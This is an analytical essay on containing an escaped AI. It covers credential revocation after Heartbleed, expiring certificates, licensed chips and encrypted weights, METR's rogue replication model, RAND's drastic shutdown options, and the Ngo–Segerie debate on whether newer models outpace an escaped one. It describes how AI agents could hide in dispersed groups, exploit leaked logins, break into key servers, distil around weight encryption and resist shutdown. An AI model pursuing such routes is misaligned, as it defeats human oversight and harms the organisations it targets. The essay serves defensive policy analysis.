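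### How completely people revoke things

Revocation works well when one company both runs the service and checks the login. If Amazon closes an account, the account is closed everywhere. Revocation is harder when an AI has thousands of stolen logins, because thousands of separate owners would have to notice and respond.

Heartbleed, a bug in the OpenSSL software that many websites use to encrypt their connections, showed how owners behave when they know they should revoke a key. An attacker could send a vulnerable server a short message with a false length attached, and the server would return up to 64 kilobytes of adjacent memory. That memory could include the site's private key, which would let the attacker impersonate the site. The attack left no trace in OpenSSL's logs, so every affected owner had to assume that the key had been stolen.

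The Heartbleed flaw became public on 7 April 2014, together with a patch. Because a stolen key would still work after patching, owners also had to get a new certificate with a new key and revoke the old certificate. In *Analysis of SSL Certificate Reissues and Revocations in the Wake of Heartbleed*, Zhang, Choffnes and colleagues (2014) checked whether they did, using certificates from the million most popular web domains.

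Three weeks after the announcement, website owners had not replaced 73% of the vulnerable certificates and had not revoked 87% of them. Daily revocations had risen as much as 40-fold, but from a low base, and they dropped sharply at weekends. Zhang and colleagues found that the delay came from the website owners and not from the companies that issue certificates, which had updated more than 95% of their lists of revoked certificates within the previous day.

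Many owners who did respond to Heartbleed left out a step. In 60% of cases where they replaced a certificate, they didn't revoke the old one. A fifth of those old certificates were valid for at least two more years. The security company Netcraft found that only 14% of affected sites had replaced the certificate, revoked the old one and changed the key. According to Netcraft's *Keys left unchanged in many Heartbleed replacement certificates*, another 5% had obtained a new certificate for the same key, and their administrators probably believed they had fixed the problem.

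Even a correct revocation worked only in browsers that checked for it. Around that time, none of the browsers built into iPhones, Android phones and Windows phones did.

Owners are no quicker to disable leaked logins. GitGuardian, a company that searches for passwords and access keys that programmers have published by mistake, tested a set that had worked in 2022. Its report *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) states that nearly 70% of them still worked in January 2025 and more than 64% in January 2026. So owners disabled less than a tenth of those still working in January 2025 over the next year. At that pace, at least half of those still working in 2026 would still work seven years later.

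GitGuardian's explanation is plausible, though the company sells products for finding and managing such secrets. Companies often don't know which of their programs use a given key, and GitGuardian says they leave the key active for fear of causing an outage. An escaped AI could exploit that fear. The agents that broke into Hugging Face started by collecting logins that users had left exposed online.

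### Access that expires unless someone renews it

One solution is to use certificates that expire soon after they are issued. A thief's copy of the key then loses its value even if the owner never revokes it.

Ma, Faulkenberry and colleagues studied cases in which outsiders held valid keys for websites they no longer had any right to, for instance after a domain changed owners. They estimated that cutting the maximum life of a certificate from 398 days to 90 would reduce this exposure by 75%. A simple calculation gives a similar figure. If a key leaks at a random point in the certificate's life, it remains valid for half that life on average, so the same change would cut the average exposure from 199 days to 45, or about 77%.

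Browser makers and certificate issuers have since agreed to shorten the maximum certificate lifetime further. It fell to 200 days in March 2026 and is due to fall to 100 days in 2027 and 47 in 2029. A key that leaked at a random point in a 47-day lifetime would work for a little over three weeks more on average. Such short lifetimes are practical only because software can now renew certificates automatically, but automatic renewal also lets an intruder who still controls the website's server collect the new certificate.

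Cloud companies could make access to computing power expire unless customers prove every few weeks who they are and what they are running. A forgotten or stolen account would then eventually close by itself, though honest customers would dislike the checks and an AI with a human accomplice might pass them every time.

### Chips that need a licence

Some researchers want to build expiry into AI chips themselves. In one version, known as offline licensing, it would work like this:

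1. The manufacturer gives each chip a unique identity and the means to verify a regulator's digital signature.
2. The chip's owner applies for a licence, and the regulator signs one for that chip and a set amount of computation, say a month's worth.
3. The chip verifies the signature and deducts from the allowance as it works.
4. When the allowance runs out, the chip stops or slows down until the owner loads a new licence.

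The owner can load the licence from a file, so the chip doesn't need an internet connection. The regulator cuts off a stolen chip by refusing its next licence, whereas AACS LA had to put each revocation on new discs to reach the players. With monthly licences, a thief could use the chip for two weeks on average and a month at most, unless he rationed the allowance.

Requiring chips to have regularly renewed licences could work well against an AI whose accomplices had bought or smuggled a rack of them, but much less well against an AI that had hijacked someone else's. The rightful owner would keep applying for licences and the regulator would keep granting them, because neither would know about the intruder. If the regulator did know, it could refuse to renew the licences for a whole data centre, but that would also shut out the centre's honest customers.

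Licensing would also not cover chips sold before the scheme began or chips from manufacturers outside it. Gaming cards would probably be exempt, although they can run fairly capable models. The person holding a chip also has plenty of time to attack its lock, as hackers did with the Xbox 360's disc drive.

A related proposal is to lock the weights instead of the chip. The developer stores the weights only in encrypted form. Before a machine can run them, it must send a key server a signed description of its hardware and software. If the developer has approved that combination, the server sends the decryption key to a protected part of the machine, where even its owner is not supposed to be able to read it. Somebody who steals the encrypted file can't run it on their own machine.

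That protection has to be in place before the leak. It does nothing about open-weight models or existing unencrypted copies. An AI that broke into the key server could approve its own machines. An escaped AI might also get around the encryption by training an unprotected model on its own outputs, though that model would probably be less capable.

Nvidia's data-centre chips have had the basic features for running encrypted models since the H100, but a developer has to choose to use them and keep no unprotected copies of the model. As of 2026, renewable licences still appear to be only a proposal. Much of the political interest has been in where chips are, the subject of the Chip Security Act, a US bill introduced in 2025. Knowing a chip's location would help investigators find smuggled hardware but wouldn't disable the chip.

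### Hidden groups of agents

METR's *The Rogue Replication Threat Model*, which Clymer, Wijk and Barnes published in November 2024, examines whether AI agents could survive and multiply if none of these new controls were in place. In its scenario, a model's weights get out, agents running on them earn money and obtain computing power, and their numbers grow while they avoid being shut down. METR found no decisive barrier at any of these steps, and it doubted in particular that authorities could shut down agents dispersed into many small, hidden groups.

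Wijk defended a similar view in the forum exchange. He thought that once the agents had money, they would need to get GPUs, set them up and stay hidden. To get GPUs, they could recruit people to buy them in shops, have online orders delivered through intermediaries, or set up fake AI companies. Even if the United States and its allies bought up or confiscated gaming cards, other countries might not. The agents could house the machines with data-centre operators who ask few questions, or in ordinary office buildings, since running a model for a small group wouldn't take that much power.

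His opponent replied that large numbers would be a disadvantage for the agents, because the more work they did, the more traces they would leave. He conceded that it is hard to stop them from earning money through crime, but thought it relatively easy to stop them from spending it on computing power. That would mean controlling who can buy or rent servers with eight H100 chips, which others doubted was possible. One participant reported renting three such servers the week before without any identity check.

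Finding most of the agents may not be enough, because any surviving group could start again. Suppose the agents form 100 separate groups, and investigators have a 95% chance of finding each within a year, independently of the others. They would find 95 groups on average, which is an excellent result for most purposes, but the chance of finding all 100 is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%.

| Chance of finding each group | Groups left, on average | Chance of finding all 100 |
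|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 0.003% |
| 95% | 5 | 0.6% |
| 99% | 1 | 37% |

This calculation depends heavily on the groups being independent. Copies of one model may make the same mistakes, so an investigator who learns how one group hides may be able to find the rest. The groups may also share a supplier or keep in touch with one another, and police often break up criminal networks by following such links. Wijk assumes that each group has enough skill and labour to organise its security differently.

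He claimed only that AIs of roughly human ability might be hard to shut down completely, even with a concerted effort. He thought the world could shut them out of most of the supply of GPUs, and that their position would get worse as governments handled new chips more carefully. He didn't expect them to obtain as much as 5% of all GPUs, or to take over the world from hiding.

That seems right, and consistent with most of what his opponent said. Controls on computing power could keep the agents few and poor without eliminating them. How much harm a few remaining copies could do depends on the AI's abilities, and a few dozen copies of a very capable one might be enough for a serious attack.

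Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) warn in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* that containment may fail if an AI gains control of substantial resources before anyone detects the danger. They recommend that governments track computing resources, and they found no clear threshold for when such an incident should trigger an emergency response.

### Last resorts

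If an AI had spread around the world and threatened a catastrophe, a government might consider much more drastic steps. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a paper from the research organisation RAND, examines three, chosen because they might reach the whole world and the United States could conceivably carry them out alone and at short notice. Vermeer told Vox that "people throw out these wild options as viable possibilities" without working out whether they would succeed (*How to kill a rogue AI*, 2026).

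The most violent option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth. Each explosion would produce an electromagnetic pulse, which induces a voltage in wires and circuits on the ground. At its peak strength of 50,000 volts per metre, the pulse would put 500 volts across a conductor one centimetre long, enough to destroy small components. But a windowless building with metal siding would weaken the pulse tenfold, and the construction of many data centres may at least partly shield them. Nobody can find out how much equipment would fail unless someone sets off a weapon.

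The strongest part of each pulse would cover only about 100,000 square kilometres. Vermeer estimates that covering the mainland United States would take 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land about 150. Other nuclear powers could easily mistake the explosions for an attack and respond in kind. The pulses would also wreck power grids, which might hurt the people fighting the AI more than the AI itself if it had backups and shielded robots.

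Another option is to shut down the internet so that the AI's copies could no longer spread or coordinate. Vermeer considers three ways to do this.

Networks constantly exchange information about which addresses they can reach. If the companies that run the internet's main routes all withdrew this information at once, nearly everything would become unreachable. The US government would need control of almost all these companies at the same time, and most are probably based abroad. It might instead revoke the certificates that secure some of the routing information, but relatively few networks used the system that checks them.

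Attacking the domain name system, which translates web addresses into numerical ones, looks more practical. Twelve organisations run its 13 root servers, and nine of those organisations are based in the United States. If the root servers stopped working, most lookups would fail after about a day, once copies of the records held elsewhere expired. This would badly affect people, but a capable AI could store the numerical addresses and carry on.

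Cutting physical connections would be harder for the AI to get around. The world has more than 1,500 internet exchange points, where networks connect to one another, and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables. Vermeer thinks disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and some important groups of cables could disrupt most traffic. Private links and satellites would still carry some traffic.

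A shutdown would also disrupt payments, emergency services and much of industry, and the forum post warns that cities would eventually run out of food. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI. People would still have to find and delete the copies, and organise the search without the internet.

Vermeer's third option is to release other AI programs against the escaped one. He describes "digital vermin", which would spread from machine to machine and use up the computing power the AI needs, and a "hunter/killer" AI, which would track down copies and delete them. The hunter could use whole data centres, while its target would have to scavenge for computing power. But the hunter would need to break into computers and adapt as well as the escaped AI does, and its makers would have to keep it under control. Vermeer suspects that these requirements may conflict. Restrictions tight enough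 to be safe may cause the hunter to lose, and looser ones may allow it to escape too.

He still considers this approach more likely to work than the other two, though highly speculative. Overall, he concludes that existing tools probably would not work against an AI that has spread worldwide. He recommends research into better tools, plans agreed with other countries before a crisis, and above all prevention.

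Vermeer's conclusions apply to an extreme case, an AI that can survive without human maintainers and already threatens people on a large scale. He deliberately leaves out local measures, such as dividing up networks or cutting the power to a data centre, and says they would probably be better when the targets are known. Against an AI that still pays for a few dozen servers, closing its accounts should do more than an attack on the domain name system, with almost no harm to anyone else.

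Some preparation would help in either case. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a RAND exercise in which participants played senior US officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (2025), which considers military hacking agents that escape control, recommends developing AI defences against them and keeping non-digital backups for essential services. A waterworks that staff can run by hand can keep supplying water even if nobody has found the AI.

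## Would newer AI leave an escaped AI behind

An escaped AI that nobody can fully shut down might still matter less each year as newer systems overtake it, as happened with the leaked LLaMA weights. Richard Ngo, who disagreed with Wijk in the exchange about GPUs, made this argument in 2024 in reply to Charbel-Raphael Segerie, then at the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA in Paris. Segerie's post *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation* had warned that an AI able to copy itself and adapt could become impossible to remove.

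### Ngo's argument and Segerie's

Ngo's argument has five premises.

1. An escaped AI lives on the fringes of society and constantly has to fight off attempts to find it and shut it down.
2. To stay relevant, it must improve itself as fast as the leading AI companies improve their models.
3. It has far less computing power than they do.
4. If it grows large enough to spend serious money, it must also fool the police and everyone else who might notice.
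5. Meanwhile, people will be running millions of other models on purpose, some of them on sensitive work such as AI research.

He concluded that an escaped AI of roughly human ability, or slightly above, would fall behind. He worried more about models that people had put in trusted positions and whose aims might differ from what their developers intended. He made an exception for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, which he said could overcome all these obstacles.

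Ngo compared escaped AIs to North Korea's weapons programme in a world where the United States and China are racing to build something far worse than nuclear weapons. North Korea would be a real problem, but a smaller one, and it would fall further behind as the race went on.

Segerie thought time would favour an escaped AI, because it could spread again after surviving in just one place, and copies that avoided shutdown would make more copies. Over many generations, selection would favour copies that hide well, resist removal and acquire resources, whatever the original AI's goals. He didn't expect the first such AI to kill everyone, but he found the next generation terrifying. He estimated a 60% chance that an AI able to adapt fully, including by hiding and resisting shutdown, would start an irreversible loss of human control.

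Ngo considered the argument from selection weak. Segerie agreed that evolution is very slow compared with deliberate design, but he expected much of the improvement to come from people, since open-source developers keep finding ways to shrink models and spread them across several machines. Selection also requires copies that differ in ways they can pass on. Copying a weights file exactly creates no such differences, so an escaped AI would have to change its weights, its harness or the notes it passes on.

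### Does an escaped AI have to keep up?

Whether Ngo's second premise holds depends on what the escaped AI is trying to do. It would need to be close to the frontier to defeat a well-defended government or AI company, but it needs only a certain absolute level of capability to lock the files of a hospital that hasn't updated its computers. Guan and colleagues built their worm on an open-weight model from the year before.

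Ngo didn't deny that such an AI could do harm. When Segerie described an AI that nobody could get rid of and would kill some people, Ngo answered that this harm was very small compared with the benefits of AI. So they disagreed partly about how much harm is enough to matter. The argument that newer AI leaves an escaped one behind is a much stronger reason to doubt a takeover than to doubt years of damage to poorly protected organisations.

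The first premise isn't certain either. One participant in the discussion saw only about a 60% chance that people would be cautious enough to hunt down all autonomous AIs. He knew of no law against an AI running on its own, and a worldwide response might need the support of dozens of countries. If the AIs behaved like small companies and caused no obvious damage, governments might leave them alone.

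Ngo replied that the response would depend on scale, because an AI spending millions of dollars on computing power would give investigators many chances to detect it. An AI that stays small may survive, but it has little computing power to improve itself.

### Research with a hundredth of the chips

Ngo's third premise, that the AI would have far less computing power than its rivals, would matter little if progress came mainly from clever ideas. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, offers a simple way to think about this. She wanted to estimate how much AI must be speeding up Anthropic's researchers, and assumed that labour and computing power for experiments are about equally important:

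rate of discovery ∝ √(labour × computing power)

In this model, a lab that quadruples its labour without adding chips only doubles its rate of discovery, because researchers also need chips to test their ideas.

The same formula gives a rough estimate of how fast an escaped AI could improve. Suppose it has a hundredth of a leading company's computing power, and the company's models double in ability every six months. If the escaped AI could match the company's labour, it would make discoveries at a tenth of the company's rate and take five years to double its ability. But its labour consists of copies of itself running on the same chips, so it would probably have about a hundredth of the company's labour too. It would then make discoveries at a hundredth of the company's rate and take fifty years to double its ability.

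The estimate is too pessimistic about the escaped AI in one respect, because the AI could read published research, and copying a method takes much less work than discovering it. Computing power may also matter less than the formula implies. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) points out that extra labour has already roughly doubled the speed of progress without a shortage of computing power preventing it, which rules out the strongest claims that such a shortage must hold research back. Davidson still finds it plausible that a shortage will slow research later. Some improvements may also appear only in very large training runs, which an escaped AI could hardly carry out in secret.

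Another participant in the 2024 discussion thought that an AI good enough at hacking could take over most of the internet, and so might have more computing power than the leading companies. But most machines on the internet are poorly suited to AI work, as the calculation for two million television boxes showed. The premise that the companies would have more computing power looks sound unless the AI captures large data centres, whose owners have good reason to notice.

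### Upgrading to a newer model

An escaped AI could download a newer open-weight model instead of doing its own research, install it on its machines and give it the old model's notes, logins and money. It would then stay roughly as far behind the frontier as open-weight models are, which was about four to seven months in 2026, instead of falling further behind every year.

The biggest weakness in Ngo's argument is that an escaped AI only has to adopt what other people give away, whereas his second premise says it has to improve itself as fast as the leading companies improve their models. Its hardware limits how much it gains this way. GLM-5.2 has 700 billion parameters, so an AI running on single GPUs would have to wait for a smaller model of the same quality.

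One participant asked why an AI that was good at hacking couldn't steal the leading companies' progress. That would remove the lag, but the AI would need a lot of hardware to run a stolen model, such as the 160 chips in Wijk's example. Theft also gets harder with time, because an AI that escaped two years ago would have to break into a company that protects its weights using models developed since then. The AI's best chance would be soon after its escape or with help from an employee.

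It is less clear that the upgraded system would still be the same AI. A model's habits and aims, if it has any, come mostly from training and are stored in its weights, as with the OpenAI research model's habit of using improvised message boards. A newly downloaded model would have different habits. It might refuse to continue the work, do it badly, or follow the old notes as faithfully as it would follow a person's instructions.

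The last possibility is realistic because the text around a model can strongly influence how an agent behaves. *Personality Self-Replicators* discusses agents whose personality might copy itself in this way, and notes that their abilities vary with the language model they run on. Such an agent could move between models and keep its memory and instructions.

An escaped AI that cared about its own aims would therefore have a reason to hesitate before upgrading to a newer model. It could try to train the new model to share its aims, but AI developers with far more resources still can't reliably give a model the aims they choose. If it didn't upgrade, it would fall behind newer AI. Some copies might upgrade anyway, and by Segerie's reasoning those would be the ones to survive.

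Defenders may not care whether the system is still the same one after its model is replaced. If the same stolen accounts pay for the same servers and hospitals keep losing their files, swapping in a newer model has made the problem worse. But a change of aims could matter a lot if the first model was unusually hostile and its replacement was not.

### What an early lead could buy

An escaped frontier AI would be strongest relative to its opponents on the first day. It might use that time to acquire things that remain useful after newer models overtake it, such as money, human helpers and hidden access to computer systems.

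Hidden access, such as the back door that Conficker left on infected machines, can last a long time. A newer AI could search for it, but someone would have to direct the AI to the right systems, and many organisations wouldn't know they had a reason to look.

Money is even more useful, because it buys current technology. An AI with a few million dollars and a front company could pay for access to the newest commercial models, the same systems that were supposed to make it obsolete. The companies selling this access could cut the AI off if they realised it was the customer.

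It may not be able to earn that much. *The Agentic Clusterfuck* argues that a lone AI couldn't support itself in a crowded market, because any established firm could start another AI worker for less than the lone AI spends to keep running. Crime wouldn't support it either, because cartels and hostile intelligence agencies would use AI for the same purposes and have the same advantages as those firms, on a smaller scale.

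Competition does most to hold back an escaped AI that pays for its computing power. If it pushed the earnings of the AI on rented servers in the earlier example down from $1.50 an hour to the $1 it pays for a GPU, that AI would have nothing left for making copies and would stop spreading. But an AI on hijacked machines doesn't pay for computing power, so it could undercut legitimate firms and still make a profit. It could also steal money instead of working for it.

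Allies might be the advantage an escaped AI keeps longest. Criminals could sell it computing power for cryptocurrency, and a government might protect it if it attacked that government's enemies. Both would have their own reasons to keep it running, and they could install newer models for it. People would then be at least partly in charge of the AI again, making it a problem for the police or diplomats as well as for computer security.

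### Are the newer systems on the defenders' side?

In his fifth premise, Ngo mentions the millions of newer models to show that there are bigger dangers than an escaped AI. But those same models would have to outclass the escaped AI, and if they can't be trusted, having more of them is less reassuring.

Newer AI doesn't automatically solve the problem of an escaped AI. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects that for the models OpenAI builds next, the main methods of checking safety will keep getting worse, and that the models will become more aware that someone is testing them (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). In the Hugging Face break-in, the intruder was itself the newest system, a model that OpenAI had not yet released.

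Even trustworthy models protect only the systems people assign them to protect. An AI that answers a company's customer emails does nothing for the company's firewall, however capable the AI is. One cybersecurity worker, responding to a later version of Ngo's argument, guessed that at least two in three companies couldn't hold out for more than a few weeks against an attacker of medium skill. That guess is probably too pessimistic, since many of the worker's customers call because someone has just hacked them.

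Defenders will probably protect their most valuable machines best. Chips that can run a frontier model are expensive, so their owners should be willing to pay for good AI security and to restart a data centre if necessary. That would push an escaped AI towards neglected machines, where it could still do harm but couldn't run or train a large model.

Import AI (2026), a newsletter, suggests a more active defence, in which people may need to release their own AI agents onto the internet to act like white blood cells against hostile ones. These agents would resemble the hunter that Vermeer considered, and their makers would have the same difficulty controlling them.

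### How quickly a fixed AI falls behind

Suppose a frontier AI escapes and never improves, while defenders always use the newest models. Their ability equals the escaped AI's on the day of the escape and then doubles every D months. After t months they are ahead by a factor of

2^(t/D)

If D is six months, defenders are four times as capable after a year and 16 times after two.

| Defenders' ability doubles every | Lead after 1 year | Lead after 2 years | Ten times ahead after |
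|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 16 times | 256 times | 10 months |
| 6 months | 4 times | 16 times | 20 months |
| 12 months | 2 times | 4 times | 3 years 4 months |
| 24 months | 1.4 times | 2 times | 6 years 8 months |
| Never (a pause) | None | None | Never |

These paces are realistic by at least one measure. METR tracks the length of the tasks that AI agents can reliably complete, in hours of human expert work. According to The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026), that length had been doubling about every seven months, and more recently every three to four. But the table is a better guide to timing than to safety, because an AI that can handle tasks 16 times as long isn't necessarily 16 times as good at keeping intruders out.

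Most organisations don't use the newest models. If a company's defensive AI is always six months behind the newest model, it will take six months to match an AI that was the newest when it escaped, however fast AI improves.

| Frontier doubles every | Company's ability on the day of the escape | After 6 months | After 1 year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.25 | 1 | 4 |
| 6 months | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
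| 12 months | 0.7 | 1 | 1.4 |

Ability is measured on a scale where the escaped AI is 1. Faster progress makes this company safer after a year but much more exposed on the first day, because being six months behind the frontier then means a larger gap in ability.

An escaped AI that keeps upgrading stops falling further behind. If it always runs a six-month-old open model, it stays at half the ability of the most up-to-date defenders when D is six months, and at a quarter when D is three months. It stays level with a company whose defences are also always six months old.

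### Evidence that the pace has increased

In November 2026, OpenAI published data that seemed to show its models improving much faster than before. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the data for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The data cover 13 models that OpenAI has trained since GPT-3.5, and measure how well each predicts text from the company's own code after pretraining, the first stage of training. The measure, log-perplexity, is lower for better predictions, and it fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast.

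If the figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability that models assigned to the correct next piece of text rose by about 2% a year before February and 17% a year afterwards. That is a big change, but it doesn't mean models are gaining ability seven times as fast.

One reason is that the measure leaves out everything a model learns after pretraining. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that GPT-5.2 scores little better on it than GPT-4, which came out almost three years earlier. OpenAI made most of its progress in that period through post-training. The measure therefore understates the earlier rate of progress and makes the acceleration look larger than it was. Mowshowitz also mentions a concern that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement, though he doubts it.

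The jump may also be temporary. The pseudonymous gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of delayed research at once. If so, extending the new trend line far into the future would be a mistake.

Broader measures suggest a smaller acceleration. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR found no matching break in the trend on the Epoch Capabilities Index or another index, MCI. METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how much they benefit from producing more text as they work. Earlier in the year, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to models trained to reason at length.

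According to Cotra's account of a METR investigation, progress at Anthropic was about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as in the year before, probably because AI now does much of the research. Anthropic had most of the supporting evidence redacted, so outsiders can't check it. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR (2026) also warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that AI's research abilities are getting harder to measure.

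The evidence thus supports a doubling of the pace better than a sevenfold increase. In the example, doubling the pace would cut D from six months to three, so defenders with the newest models would be ten times ahead after ten months instead of twenty.

### What a pause would change

If AI companies stopped building more capable models, an escaped AI would no longer fall behind, because it could ignore the pause and keep improving. Segerie raised this in reply to Ngo.

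How much a pause in AI development would help an escaped AI depends on how fast it can improve alone. If it doubled its ability every two years, it would be twice as capable as the defenders' best models after a two-year pause, but only an eighth as capable without the pause. By the rough calculation, an AI with a hundredth of a company's chips and labour would double its ability only every fifty years, so it would gain about 3% during a two-year pause.

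A pause that applied only to the leading companies would be riskier. Open-weight developers could catch up with the frontier in well under a year, and an escaped AI could download their models and match the defenders.

Ngo argued that a world able to pause AI development could also easily restrict escaped AIs, presumably through the same controls on chips. Another participant gave this about a 60% chance of being right, but thought it mattered that ordinary AI projects have human employees whom a government can find and order to stop, while an escaped AI may have none. He guessed that powerful escaped AIs could make a serious attempt at a slowdown 20% less likely to work.

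A pause would also help some defenders. Companies could keep installing existing models and patches, so those six months behind would have time to catch up. In the example, the slow company would reach the escaped AI's level and stay there, which is worse than pulling ahead but better than where it started.

People who want to slow AI development mostly have other dangers in mind. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) proposes that companies agree on limits that none will cross until they are better at understanding and monitoring their models. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), writing as Anthropic's chief science officer, wants to prevent AI from improving itself without human oversight while researchers are still uncertain how to give it the aims its developers intend. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*,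 Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) call slowing down "extremely necessary and urgent", though they think there are better ways to do it than limiting perplexity.

These reasons also apply to escaped AI, because continued progress makes the next escape more dangerous. If ability doubles every six months, an AI that escapes a year from now will start with four times the ability of one that escapes today. The year of progress that makes the older AI obsolete also produces the newer one, and companies with six-month-old defences will be as far behind the newer AI as they were behind the older one when it escaped.

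A pause would therefore weaken this protection most if a dangerous AI had already escaped and could improve itself. As of late 2026 nobody had reported a full escape, so a pause would give up little of this protection and would allow more time to prevent a first escape.
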